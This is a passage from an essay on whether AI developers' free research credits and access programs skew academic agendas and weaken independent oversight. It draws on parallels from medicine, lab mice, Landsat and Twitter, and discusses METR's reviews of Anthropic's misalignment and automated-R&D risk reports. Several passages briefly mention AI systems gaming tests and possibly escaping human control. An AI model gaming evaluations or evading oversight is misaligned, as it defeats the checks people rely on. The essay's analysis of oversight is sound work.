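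These ties were also concentrated. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all years of company support, with years counted separately for each company. Small credit awards probably spread support more widely. If so, they would do less to build up a few favored researchers but could affect the early choices of many more people.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. A search for credits in papers' acknowledgments could miss a similarly large share. But receiving credits doesn't always prevent criticism. Two of the study's four authors belong to a research center that has received Azure credits from Microsoft, one of the companies they studied.

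### What sponsors chose to study in medicine

Health researchers have been examining sponsorship for much longer. In 2018 Alice Fabbri, Lisa Bero and colleagues published a scoping review of 36 articles on how companies influence research agendas. According to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), the 19 articles comparing research topics across sponsors showed that companies favored products and activities they could sell. Medical companies funded research on drugs and devices, while food companies funded more studies of single nutrients, which they can add to products, than of whole diets.

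*Outcomes, Interventions and Funding in Randomised Research Published in High-Impact Journals* compared 356 clinical trials and found that drugs made up 77% of the treatments tested in trials with industry funding and 44% in trials without it. Treatments other than drugs, devices and procedures made up 6% and 41%, respectively. Drug companies have an obvious reason to pay for drug trials, and public funders may deliberately support what those companies leave out, so the difference doesn't mean that companies persuaded anyone to abandon other treatments.

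Companies can also fund research that draws attention away from their products. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study in which 40% of food industry projects looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of poor health, and 10% looked at highly processed food. According to the University of Sydney, only Coca-Cola and a research center run by Mars had disclosed enough about their projects to be included. The figures therefore don't represent the whole industry.

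Bero gave a clearer example in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Tobacco companies paid for research through the Center for Indoor Air Research, but none of its peer-reviewed projects dealt with secondhand smoke. Topics included whether carpet fumes were harmful and whether office plants improved the air. Bero calls this "distracting research". Seven of the articles in the 2018 review used companies' internal documents to study such strategies. No comparable documents about AI credit programs are public, so outsiders can't tell whether companies discuss their awards in this way.

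Surveys offer some evidence that closer ties to industry affect how scientists choose their questions. Blandinières and Pellens (2021), in *Scientist's Industry Engagement and the Research Agenda*, found that German scientists who engaged more with industry gave more weight to commercial considerations when choosing a topic and were less likely to choose one for its contribution to current scientific debates. But scientists with commercial interests may be more likely to seek out companies, and *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* warns that survey respondents may not notice outside influences on their choices. Scholars still disagree about whether industry skews academic agendas overall.

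*The 'snowball effect'*, a study of people who took alcohol industry money early in their careers, notes that there has been little research on how scientists decide whether to seek such funding. If credits redirect academics' research, they would do so when academics decide whether to apply.

### How far a $1,000 award resembles a drug trial

A company that sponsors a drug trial may need the result to get its product approved. In a survey Bero described, 92% of academics who had led industry-funded drug trials said the sponsor was involved in the design. Credit applicants normally design their studies without the developer's involvement. OpenAI can choose which proposals to support, but it has little at stake in any single $1,000 project. The award also doesn't cover salaries, so few researchers would build a career around it.

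A closer medical comparison would be a company giving free pills to a doctor who had planned her own trial. The figures on drug trials and food research don't isolate arrangements like that, so they can't show how large an effect to expect from credits. They do support the more general point that sponsors tend to pay for research involving their own products, which is true of credits almost by definition.

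OpenAI's list of research topics includes bias in its own models and their misuse, which makes it quite different from Coca-Cola's interest in exercise. The equivalent for Coca-Cola would be to invite studies of how its drinks damage health.

Strauss and colleagues argue that AI companies' reports on risk focus on people who misuse models and ignore similar harm from ordinary commercial use. Bero makes a related point about gambling companies, which have funded research on the psychology and genes of people with gambling problems. A credit program that mainly funded studies of misuse could similarly lead researchers to examine bad users more than risky products. This is a weak criticism of OpenAI's program as written, because it includes fairness and societal impact, but it might still apply to the awards OpenAI actually makes, which aren't public.

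### Did developers' priorities need more researchers?

Developers could reply that some of their preferred topics needed more attention, so drawing academics toward them did some good. This was plausible for certain questions about advanced AI. All participants from leading AI companies interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said their colleagues regularly discussed AI systems that could automate AI research. Academics described much more skepticism. One said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

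If that stigma is common, credits from a company that takes the question seriously could help a researcher who has trouble finding support elsewhere. The AI safety community may in turn look down on traditional academic research, as one participant in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suspected. Both observations come from small numbers of interviews, so they show that such attitudes exist but not how much research they prevented.

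The argument is weaker for AI safety as a whole. At the conferences Chalkidis and Søgaard searched, the number of safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025, and their share of all papers rose from 9% to 12%. But "safety" here includes a lot of work on hate speech and factual errors, so the category is too broad for judging whether a narrower topic, such as how to keep control of very capable systems, is neglected.

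A developer's priorities can include questions that researchers have neglected. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies had published very little on the safety of AI agents by March 2025, even as agents became popular. OpenAI's 2026 fellowship made supervising agents a priority, which could bring much-needed outside researchers into the area.

Other gaps are less likely to appeal to developers. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* scored how thoroughly developers and outsiders reported on seven kinds of social impact, from 0 for nothing to 3 for a detailed evaluation. Outsiders averaged 2.64, while the reports developers published with their models averaged 0.77. The comparison favors outsiders somewhat, because the team searched specifically for outsiders' papers on these subjects and accepted only peer-reviewed ones. Even so, outsiders often evaluated bias and unequal performance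 in detail where developers reported little. One company employee told the team that, in the current political climate, bias was "something we downplay".

Academics have therefore kept working on at least one subject that some developers would prefer to avoid. They have done much less on the working conditions of the people who label training data and remove harmful content. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned this work, and there were almost no outside studies of it. Outsiders also struggle to measure models' environmental impact when companies don't disclose how much computing power they use. More credits would do little for either problem, since researchers can't find out what moderators earn by prompting a model.

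Credits could help more with research on chatbot addiction. A researcher could use them to test whether a chatbot discourages a simulated user from ending a conversation, although studying the effect on real people would take longer and cost more. OpenAI's societal impact category seems broad enough to include this research, but applicants to Anthropic's safety program would have to guess whether it qualifies.

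A push toward alignment may correct a gap or create another, depending on where the new researchers come from. Addiction, for example, has two papers at the main conferences, and it loses one of its few researchers if a psychologist gives up a project on it to study how models deceive people.

Chalkidis and Søgaard doubt that companies have an economic reason to address overreliance, because fixing it may mean getting people to use their products less. A developer could help reduce that doubt by inviting proposals on deskilling and addiction as openly as Anthropic did for rare diseases.

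## What happened when other research tools became free, or stopped being free?

Economists found that when two older research tools, engineered mice and satellite images, became cheaper and easier to share, more people used them and for a wider range of subjects. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and the number of studies using that data soon fell.

These cases suggest that academics respond strongly to what a tool costs them. It is harder to tell whether the extra studies added to the total amount of research or replaced studies that would have used other tools. This is also the main uncertainty about credits.

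### Mice that DuPont stopped restricting

Biologists use mice with altered genes to study cancer and other human diseases. In the 1990s, developing a new kind took at least 18 months, so most researchers preferred to get mice from colleagues or from the Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit in Maine that breeds and distributes them. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two important kinds. Oncomice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in one tissue or organ.

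DuPont's license required even academics to report their progress every year, limit how they shared the mice, and give DuPont a share of the revenue from any product that came from the research. The US National Institutes of Health negotiated much easier terms, for Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and for Oncomice a year later. After that, academics could get both kinds from the Jackson Laboratory under a simple license that cost nothing.

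*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used these agreements to test how easier access affects research. It measured how much biologists used a mouse by counting the papers that cited the article first describing it. According to a 2008 draft of the paper, nearly all such citations come from papers that used the mouse in an experiment.

Because mouse genetics was growing anyway, the team used a comparison group of mice whose availability had not changed. Most of these were knockout mice, in which researchers have deleted a gene. The University of Utah held a patent on them but never enforced it.

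Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose that after the agreement, annual citations to the article describing a Cre-lox mouse rose 50%, from 20 to 30, while those to a similar article on a knockout mouse rose 25%, from 20 to 25. Dividing 1.5 by 1.25 gives 1.2, so the estimated effect of the agreement is a 20% increase in citations. This assumes that citations to both articles would have grown at the same rate without the agreement.

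The actual calculation uses all the articles at once:

log(expected citations) = *article* + *age* + *year* + *β* × *after*

The first three terms account for differences in popularity between articles, changes in citations as an article ages, and the growth of the whole field. *After* is 1 for a DuPont mouse once its agreement has had time to take effect, and 0 otherwise. The agreements multiplied citations by *e* to the power of *β*.

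In *Économie de la science*, a lecture on the study, Aghion (2016) gives that multiple as 1.302, a 30% increase. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% in the next three. The data covered 130 articles on DuPont's mice and 2,041 on the others. Before the agreements, the two groups' growth rates did not differ significantly, which makes the assumption behind the method more believable.

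The team also checked whether the extra citations came from new people and new subjects:

| Feature of the citing paper | Change if new to that mouse | Change if not new to that mouse |
|---|---|---|
| **Senior author** | +38% | +14%, not statistically significant |
| **Keywords** | +26% | −8%, not statistically significant |
| **Journal** | +38% | +20% |

A citation database assigned the keywords, so authors could not make their work look more original by choosing unusual ones. The growth in new keywords is good evidence that biologists used each mouse for more kinds of research.

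But a "new" author here means one who is new to a particular mouse. A professor who had worked with knockout mice for ten years would count as a new author the first time she cited an article on a Cre-lox mouse. So some of the extra research on DuPont's mice could have replaced research on other mice.

A shift of citations away from the comparison articles would be hard to detect. If every article received about the same number of citations, a 30% increase for 130 articles would equal the citations of 39 articles. Even if all of those citations had come at the expense of the 2,041 comparison articles, their citations would have fallen by only about 2%. The study is strong evidence that the agreements increased the use of DuPont's mice, but weaker evidence that they increased the total amount of research.

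A similar study of credits would face the same problem. It could show that award holders used a company's models more, but it would have to count all their other work to show whether they used other models less.

The two agreements also changed research in different ways, because they removed different obstacles. Before 1998, Cre-lox mice were hard to get. Oncomice were already available from the Jackson Laboratory, but anyone who used them for applied research risked a claim from DuPont. According to the 2008 draft, the Cre-lox agreement increased citations in basic research journals by 78%, while the Oncomouse agreement increased citations in applied journals by 56% and had no clear effect on basic ones.

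A researcher who has free API credits but worries that a jailbreak study will get her account suspended is in a similar position to the Oncomouse users. She already has access to the tool, so clearer permission might change her research more than additional credits would.

### Cheaper satellite images

Landsat is a US program that has taken satellite images of the Earth since 1972. From 1985 to 1995 a private company sold the images for $4,400 each, and buyers could not share them. The government then took the program back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share copies.

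A typical study looked at three places over time, so it needed at least two Landsat images of each. The price of those six images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them. The images became free for everyone only in 2008, when downloads increased substantially, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*.

*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) examined the 1995 change using about 24,000 papers published up to 2005. The team divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles on each side and used software to find the places each paper mentioned. Clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with far fewer good images than others. Cheaper images should make less difference where there are few to buy, so the team compared blocks that had an above-average number of good images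 in 1985 with the rest.

After 1995, the number of papers per block tripled in the well-covered blocks relative to the others, and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold. Both started from very low levels, since the average block had only 0.15 papers a year. The result was similar when the team left out China, where science was growing rapidly. Papers using Landsat also increased more than other papers in earth and environmental science, so a general rise in interest in the environment doesn't fully explain the growth.

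However, the chance that a block had any paper in a given year rose by only about 50%. If the number of papers tripled, much of the growth must have come from more papers on blocks that scientists were already studying.

Much of the growth came from authors outside the world's top 50 universities and outside high-income countries. Papers by newcomers, with no author who had used Landsat during the commercial period, covered 3,982 places that no Landsat study had examined before, compared with 1,965 for papers with at least one experienced author. Newcomers published more papers, and each was also 15% more likely to cover a new place.

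Newcomers tended to study places near home. Outside the United States, they were on average 3,196 kilometers from the new places they studied. If experienced authors had covered the same places, the average distance would have been 5,799 kilometers. Newcomers' abstracts also introduced more new words, 2.49 per paper compared with 1.73 for experienced authors. One Chinese study, for example, used the images to track a freshwater snail in Sichuan that spreads an infectious disease.

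The findings about people and subjects are weaker than the finding about the number of papers. Nagaraj and colleagues describe them as associations because they did not use the comparison between well-covered and poorly covered blocks for them. The "newcomers" also include every doctoral student at a rich American university who started using Landsat after 1995.

Still, it makes sense that people in different places would ask different questions. If credits worked the same way, a lecturer in Nairobi might test a model's medical advice in Swahili, which researchers in California might never think to check. This is a good argument for giving credits to researchers at universities that have had little access to AI models.

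Landsat is less useful for judging whether one company's free tool draws researchers away from its competitors. It had no competitors until the early 1990s, and the ones that appeared then were less important. Anyone who gets OpenAI credits has several other companies' models to choose from.

### What happened when Twitter started charging

Twitter, now called X, is a closer parallel because researchers were often studying the company that gave them access. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes its API as free and open to everyone, with extra access for verified academics. The academic version was for researchers with specific objectives (Cohen, 2022, *The Potentially Adverse Impact of Twitter 2.0 on Scientific and Research Communication*), so Twitter asked for some of the same information that AI credit programs request.

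Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and the company ended free access to its data the following year. Researchers then had to pay $100 a month for 10,000 posts or $5,000 a month for a million. The price for large organizations was $42,000 a month.

Twitter became such a common source of social data that researchers spoke of "Twitter studies", according to *So Long Twitter, and Thanks for All the Tweets* (Bastos, 2026). *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024, revised October 2025) found 33,306 studies from 2006 to 2024 that used Twitter data. The number of new studies grew by a median of 25% a year, then fell by 13%.

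The number of studies fell in 2024, the year after Twitter started charging. According to an online summary of *RIP Twitter API*, the 25% growth lasted until 2022 and slowed to 0.6% in 2023. Murtfeldt and colleagues expect the number to fall further, because many of the 2024 studies probably used posts collected while access was still free.

Murtfeldt and colleagues had no comparison group, so any estimate of the effect depends on what would have happened otherwise. For every 100 studies published in 2022, there were about 88 in 2024. If growth had continued at 25% a year, there would have been 156 in 2024, so the loss was 44%. If Twitter research had already peaked and would have stayed at 100, the loss was 12%. The 25% is a median over 16 years, so it doesn't show how fast the field was still growing at the end of that period.

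Besides the price change, Musk's takeover altered the platform itself, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave many of the same researchers something new to study. Comparing Twitter research with research on other platforms would help account for ChatGPT's effect, but it would exaggerate the loss if researchers moved from Twitter to the platforms in the comparison group.

In an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas described a survey of 167 researchers affected by Twitter's new rules. They reported more than 100 projects that they had canceled, stopped or moved to another platform. Reddit was by far the most popular alternative, followed by TikTok and YouTube.

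The survey covered people who had been affected, so it cannot show what share of all Twitter researchers gave up. About half of the respondents also worried about legal action, since X had just sued a nonprofit that documented hate speech on the platform. Some may have given up because of the legal risk as much as the price.

At least one prominent researcher blamed Twitter's new charges for halting her work on the platform. Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University, whose earlier research Twitter had partly funded, told The Verge, "I'm simply not studying Twitter at the moment" (*Twitter just closed the book on academic research*).

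A later survey suggests that many researchers would still like to study X. Mimizuka and colleagues asked researchers why they hadn't applied for the free data that European law now requires large platforms to offer. For X, 15 people said the application process was a problem and only one was not interested in the data. For LinkedIn, one person objected to the process and 20 were not interested. The numbers are small, and the team recruited people through organizations concerned with access to data, but the results make it less likely that Twitter research fell simply because academics had lost interest.

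Convenience had probably attracted researchers to Twitter. Lukito said researchers needed the platform to study the many politicians and journalists who used it, but also that it had been unusually generous with access. She gave similar reasons for their move to Reddit, TikTok and YouTube, which were popular with the public and offered some kind of API.

Some academics thought the field had relied too much on Twitter. Even in France, Germany and Spain, only about a fifth of people were active users. "There were too many generalisations made based solely on work done on Twitter," the researcher Yesilaltay told Research Professional News. His laboratory was developing tools for studying TikTok, whose videos are harder to analyze in large numbers than Twitter's text. If Twitter's data had stayed free, fewer laboratories might have made that effort.

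### How good data can narrow research

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that even sensible researchers can act like the man in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped them somewhere else. Abhishek Nagaraj, who led the Landsat study, is also a coauthor of this paper.

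In the model, several people choose among projects of unknown value over two rounds. Everyone sees the results of the first round and can copy the best of those projects in the second round. Nobody loses anything if other people choose the same project.

Suppose five researchers can choose among five projects. Each project has a 20% chance of being a breakthrough worth 10 points, a 20% chance of being worth 5, and a 60% chance of being worth nothing. If nobody knows anything more, each researcher tries a different project and earns an average of 3 points in the first round. There is a 67% chance that at least one of them finds a breakthrough, which all five can then use in the second round. The best of the five projects is worth 8 points on average, so each researcher earns about 11 points in total.

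Now suppose that everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 5 points. A researcher will choose it over an unknown one if

*M* − *E* > *p* × (*H* − *M*)

Here *M* is the value of the known project, *E* is the average value of an unknown one, *p* is the chance of a breakthrough and *H* is the value of a breakthrough. A researcher who tries an unknown project gives up 5 − 3 = 2 points on average in the first round and expects to gain 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 1 point in the second. So all five researchers choose the known project in both rounds. Nobody finds a breakthrough, and each researcher earns 10 points, one less than if they had known nothing.

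Each researcher ignores the benefit that the other four would get from her trying something new. The researchers would try the other projects if the known one were worth nothing, and they would be right to choose the known one if it were worth 10. The harm comes from knowing about a project that is good enough to discourage people from looking for a better one.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which groups of people chose among five options. Groups that knew the value of a medium option earned 5% less than groups that knew none of the values, and were 56% less likely to find the best option. Knowing about a poor option had no significant effect, and knowing about an excellent one helped.

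They found a similar pattern in research on the genes behind 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, they were 16 percentage points less likely to go on to make a major breakthrough than if they had found only unpromising genes. Finding a moderately promising gene delayed a breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years. After finding one, scientists started examining far fewer new genes.

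Diseases with promising early findings might differ from others in some way that also makes breakthroughs harder. To account for this, the team looked at human genes with a counterpart in laboratory mice, which scientists tend to study first because they are cheaper to study. By chance, those genes are more promising for some diseases than for others. The results held up when the team used only this chance variation.

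The method depends on the fact that a cheaper tool affects which questions scientists take up first, and this matters for credits too. The Landsat study includes similar evidence, since research grew most in places with plenty of good images and less in cloudy places, even if they were just as important.

The streetlight effect concerns knowledge of an option's value, while credits only lower its price. But academics also have information about which AI studies succeed. A doctoral student who has seen 50 published papers that test GPT-4o for bias knows that another one has a reasonable chance of acceptance. She knows much less about her chances with a new method for studying an open-weight model's internals. Free credits also make the safer choice cheaper.

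Competition weakens this effect. Hoelzemann and colleagues found that it was smaller when people who followed others received a smaller reward, and for diseases on which more scientists were competing. If reviewers reject another paper on GPT-4o's biases for adding nothing new, the student has a reason to try something else. Nobody has measured whether award holders repeat familiar studies more often than other researchers do.

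### One tool and many questions

The mice and Landsat cases are consistent with the streetlight effect, because a field can come to depend on one tool and still use it to study more subjects.

Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, 40 of which use tool A to study ten subjects. Tool A then becomes free, and the field publishes 150 papers a year, 100 of which use tool A to study 30 subjects. The tool's share of papers has risen from 40% to 67%, while the number of subjects studied with it has tripled. The field would look more concentrated if measured by the tools it uses, even though it might be studying a wider range of subjects.

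Murtfeldt and colleagues found studies using Twitter data across 16 disciplines and 8,914 journals, conferences and other outlets. Researchers used this one company's data to study political behavior, false information, public health and responses to disasters. OpenAI's large share of research on language models therefore does not by itself show that academics are asking a narrow set of questions.

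But a wide range of questions doesn't make up for a tool's weaknesses. If Twitter users differ from everyone else, studies of elections, vaccines and earthquakes that use Twitter data can all be wrong in the same direction. The same is true of papers on different subjects that all rely on GPT-4o.

Murray and colleagues counted keywords that were new to research with a particular mouse, and Nagaraj and colleagues counted words and places that were new to Landsat research. Those topics may not have been new to science. Biologists, for example, were presumably studying the snails in Sichuan before anyone used satellite images to do it. Both studies show that cheaper access widened the uses of a tool, but neither measured whether science as a whole covered more questions.

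### How well the comparison fits AI credits

AI credits differ from the other tools in several ways:

| | DuPont's mice after the agreements | Landsat images after 1995 | Twitter's free API | AI credits for studying models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could get access** | Researchers at nonprofit institutions | Anyone who bought an image or received a copy | Everyone, with extra access for academics | Applicants the company chooses |
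| **Choice of topic** | Not screened | Not screened | Academics stated their objectives for extra access | Anthropic requires safety or alignment; OpenAI lists topics but accepts others |
| **How long access lasted** | No fixed end | No fixed end | Until the company ended it | 12 months for OpenAI's credits |
| **Was the provider also the subject?** | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Usually |

The first two differences matter most for diversity. After 1995, nobody had to approve the idea of tracking snails from space. A reviewer with a list of priorities might well have turned it down, and a scientist who had seen the list might never have proposed it. The growth in new subjects came from people who could follow their own interests, so a program that screens topics might increase the number of studies without making them much more varied. This is less of a concern for OpenAI's program than for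 Anthropic's, because OpenAI is willing to consider other topics.

Credits also run out, whereas scientists can breed more mice and copy a satellite image for any number of colleagues. A researcher can publish the answers that credits paid for so that others can analyze them, but anyone who wants to ask the model something new has to pay again. The model may not be available for long either, since companies keep retiring old versions.

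The effects of easier access to mice took years to appear. In the 2008 draft, citations to Cre-lox mice did not rise sharply until after 2001, three years after the agreement. Scientists needed time to learn about the mice, plan experiments and train students. An API is much quicker to learn, so credits may work faster, but a year is not long to develop a new line of research and find the money to continue it.

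These changes also saved researchers more than a standard $1,000 credit award does. The DuPont agreements could save a laboratory 18 months of work, and the Landsat price cut reduced the cost of a typical study by $11,400.

The fall in Twitter research is also a poor guide to what would happen if AI companies stopped giving credits. A researcher who needed a million posts a month went from paying nothing to paying $5,000 a month. Many AI studies cost less than that in total, and plenty of researchers would pay for them. Twitter does show that a company can end free access whenever it likes, even after thousands of people have built their research around it.

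OpenAI's free ChatGPT accounts for scientists are more like the mice and satellite images, because OpenAI does not choose the projects and is rarely their subject. The older cases are reasonable evidence that these accounts could bring new people and subjects into research that uses ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence about $1,000 awards for testing OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

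## Does scrutiny paid for by the developer still count as independent oversight?

Oversight of an AI company is independent if outsiders examine its systems and the company does not control their questions, their methods or what they publish. A study the company pays for can meet this definition if the company has no say in it, and a company that pays nothing can still compromise a study's independence by blocking publication. Payment still matters because it can give a company influence it has no formal right to.

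Research done with API credits is fairly independent by this definition. Applicants write their own proposals, and OpenAI doesn't ask to approve their papers. But the company decides who gets the credits, which makes the research less independent.

### The case for taking the credits

Suppose a lecturer at a small college wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people with diabetes. She has no grant, and the test would cost $800. If she refuses the developer's credits to protect her independence, she probably won't do the study. The only people who know about the problem may then be the developer's own staff, who are less independent than she would be even if she accepted the credits.

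Credits also give the company little leverage over her. They don't cover salaries, so nobody in her department loses a job if the company dislikes the paper. The company can turn down her next application, but she can still buy the same access as any other customer. A sponsor that pays the wages of six people in a laboratory has much more leverage.

She also publishes her results, and anyone who doubts them can send the same prompts to the same model while it is still on sale. Repeating her test costs about $800, whereas a drug trial can cost millions of dollars to repeat. Many authors weaken this protection by not sharing the code and data that others would need, but they can share both without giving up their credits.

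Researchers who receive credits also have a career incentive to be critical. A paper showing that a famous chatbot endangers patients will probably get more attention than one showing that its advice is sensible, so a company that wants favorable research would do better to hire consultants than to give academics credits.

Another argument for developer funding is fairness. The company profits from the chatbot, so it is hard to see why taxpayers should bear the whole cost of testing its safety. Even some critics of the programs don't seem to object to the money itself. Longpre and colleagues, who want much stronger protection for outside researchers, call the companies' programs laudable, especially when they come with subsidized credits. They mostly criticize who controls the programs and how little the programs cover.

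### METR's reviews of Anthropic

One way to test this argument is to check whether people who depend on free access criticize the company that provides it. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers of advanced AI are on track to lose control of their systems, is a good first case. It takes no funding from AI companies and relies mostly on donations, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them for its evaluations, research and engineering. Like academics with credits, its staff get free model access from developers but are paid by someone else.

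In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

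Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

In another critical review, in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion of its earlier argument about the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR then published the original review alongside an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. Readers could therefore see what the reviewers had thought before the company responded, an exchange that stays private in most sponsored research.

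METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers a later version of the same argument. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

These reviews are good evidence that free tokens don't stop a determined evaluator from criticizing the company that supplies them. The reviews are less clear evidence of independence, because Anthropic's control over publication has varied with how much it let METR see.

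The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. That same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

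Anthropic used this authority heavily in METR's next major assessment, which was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competing developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

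The lightweight review was published in full, even though Anthropic could have vetoed it, while the deep assessment lost most of its best evidence. This makes sense, since reviewers who see more of a company's secrets have more material it will want to withhold. At the other extreme, a lecturer with API credits can publish everything she sees, but that is only the model's answers.

By the definition above, the November assessment was not fully independent, because Anthropic controlled part of what METR could publish. It was still worth having, since no outsider without that access could have done it. The right to disclose redactions helps a lot, because readers who don't know that most of the evidence is missing may trust the conclusion too much.

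### METR's own conflicts of interest

In a fundraising appeal, METR gave two examples of what it called conflicting incentives. Developers gave it free model access, in several cases even when it was not evaluating anything for them, and it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, though it excluded senior decision-makers and kept such donations below half of its funding. METR's current policy is stricter and rules out donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but METR still accepts free model access.

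METR has said that it did not intend to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight or accountability. OpenAI reviewed METR's evaluation of GPT-5 before publication, and METR redacted details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. Lucas Sato, a METR researcher, said that this had not affected the conclusions, and that such a review was reasonable for something METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

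These statements predate METR's new access to Anthropic, and the company now describes the group as an independent evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't be independent. Tokens are the main product AI companies sell, so in Gyges's view a group that refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions of dollars is not financially independent. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic can also end the arrangement if it dislikes the results.

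Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a program at the RAND Corporation, to a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. This part of the case is weaker because Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR.

The point about ending the arrangement seems more important than the one about tokens. If developers stopped giving METR tokens, it could try to raise money and buy them. But it couldn't buy access to Anthropic's unpublished safety evidence, because only Anthropic has it. A group that wants to keep seeing that evidence has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if all its funding comes from elsewhere. METR's reviews don't seem timid, but outsiders can't know what it would have written without that incentive.

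Academics with credits have much less to lose, because the company is giving them something it also sells to the public. In this respect, an unknown doctoral student is more independent than METR, but she is also far less likely to find out whether a company's internal monitoring works.

Independence may not be the hardest part of the problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, worries that people have started talking about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies before the science is ready. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so even an evaluator with no ties to anyone would lack a reliable way to check. A model may also score well on a test because its training taught it to do well on tests.

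### Why critical examples settle so little

Trišović and colleagues, the MIT team that counted which models scientists adopt, had research credits from OpenAI and still warned about science's reliance on closed models. But OpenAI had little at stake. The team was measuring models' popularity, not looking for faults in them, and a company that sells closed models would probably not object to a finding that scientists increasingly use them.

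Few skeptics would deny that people who accept free access can criticize the companies that provide it, as METR and the MIT team show. Skeptics want to know how often people hold back, and even a long list of critical publications can't show that. Suppose 1,000 groups receive credits and 400 of them find something embarrassing. If 40 of those groups soften their findings, 360 critical papers come out, and if 200 soften them, 200 come out. A defender of the program could easily find two good examples in either case.

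METR is also too prominent to be typical. Reporters would have noticed if Anthropic had cut it off after a harsh review, but they are unlikely to notice if a doctoral student publishes a harsh paper and doesn't get a second award. The student may never learn whether the paper was the reason.

Examples of timid researchers wouldn't settle the question either. Someone who drops a finding to please a company might have dropped it anyway because a supervisor disliked it.

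### The case against access programs

Longpre and colleagues call researcher access programs an inadequate substitute for independent access because the programs represent too few kinds of people, provide too little money, and are not independent of the companies' interests.

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programs. Applicants without connections might never hear back. The team thought this was partly because companies had many applications and few people to read them, so any favoritism may not have been deliberate. But a backlog still favors people with connections, since they can ask a friend to look for their application.

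This account of favoritism, like the team's other observations, came from informal discussions, and nobody counted how many applicants with and without connections succeeded. The team acknowledged that the discussions also left out people who had decided against safety research or been put off by the legal risks. The account could exaggerate favoritism, if disappointed applicants wrongly blamed it, and could also understate how many people the rules deter.

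Some of the complaint is out of date, since OpenAI now promises to answer everyone who applies. But connections still count at Anthropic when researchers want an exemption for red-teaming, according to the company's own instructions.

Thin funding limits the depth of outside scrutiny as well as the amount. A $1,000 award pays for many tests of a chatbot's short answers but far fewer tests of AI agents. If agents are riskier than chatbots, as seems likely, small awards push outside researchers toward the less dangerous product, even if no company intends this.

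A narrow range of recipients matters because people tend to test for problems they have encountered. If most recipients speak English and work at well-known universities, the program may produce many careful papers about faults that affect people like them. OpenAI's stated interest in applicants with few resources is a sensible response, but no one can tell how well it works without a list of recipients.

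The hardest objection to answer is that a credit program might be worse than nothing. Longpre and colleagues cite an argument that a patchwork of voluntary measures can make companies look open without removing the obstacles outside researchers face. If a company can point to its program whenever someone asks for deeper access, the program could reduce total scrutiny even if every study it funds is useful. Showing that this has happened would require evidence that a company was ready to open up further but decided not to because it had a program, and no such evidence is public. Still, the possibility weakens the claim that scrutiny paid for by the company must be better than none.

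### Two safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies offer two safe harbors, which are promises not to punish people who follow agreed rules.

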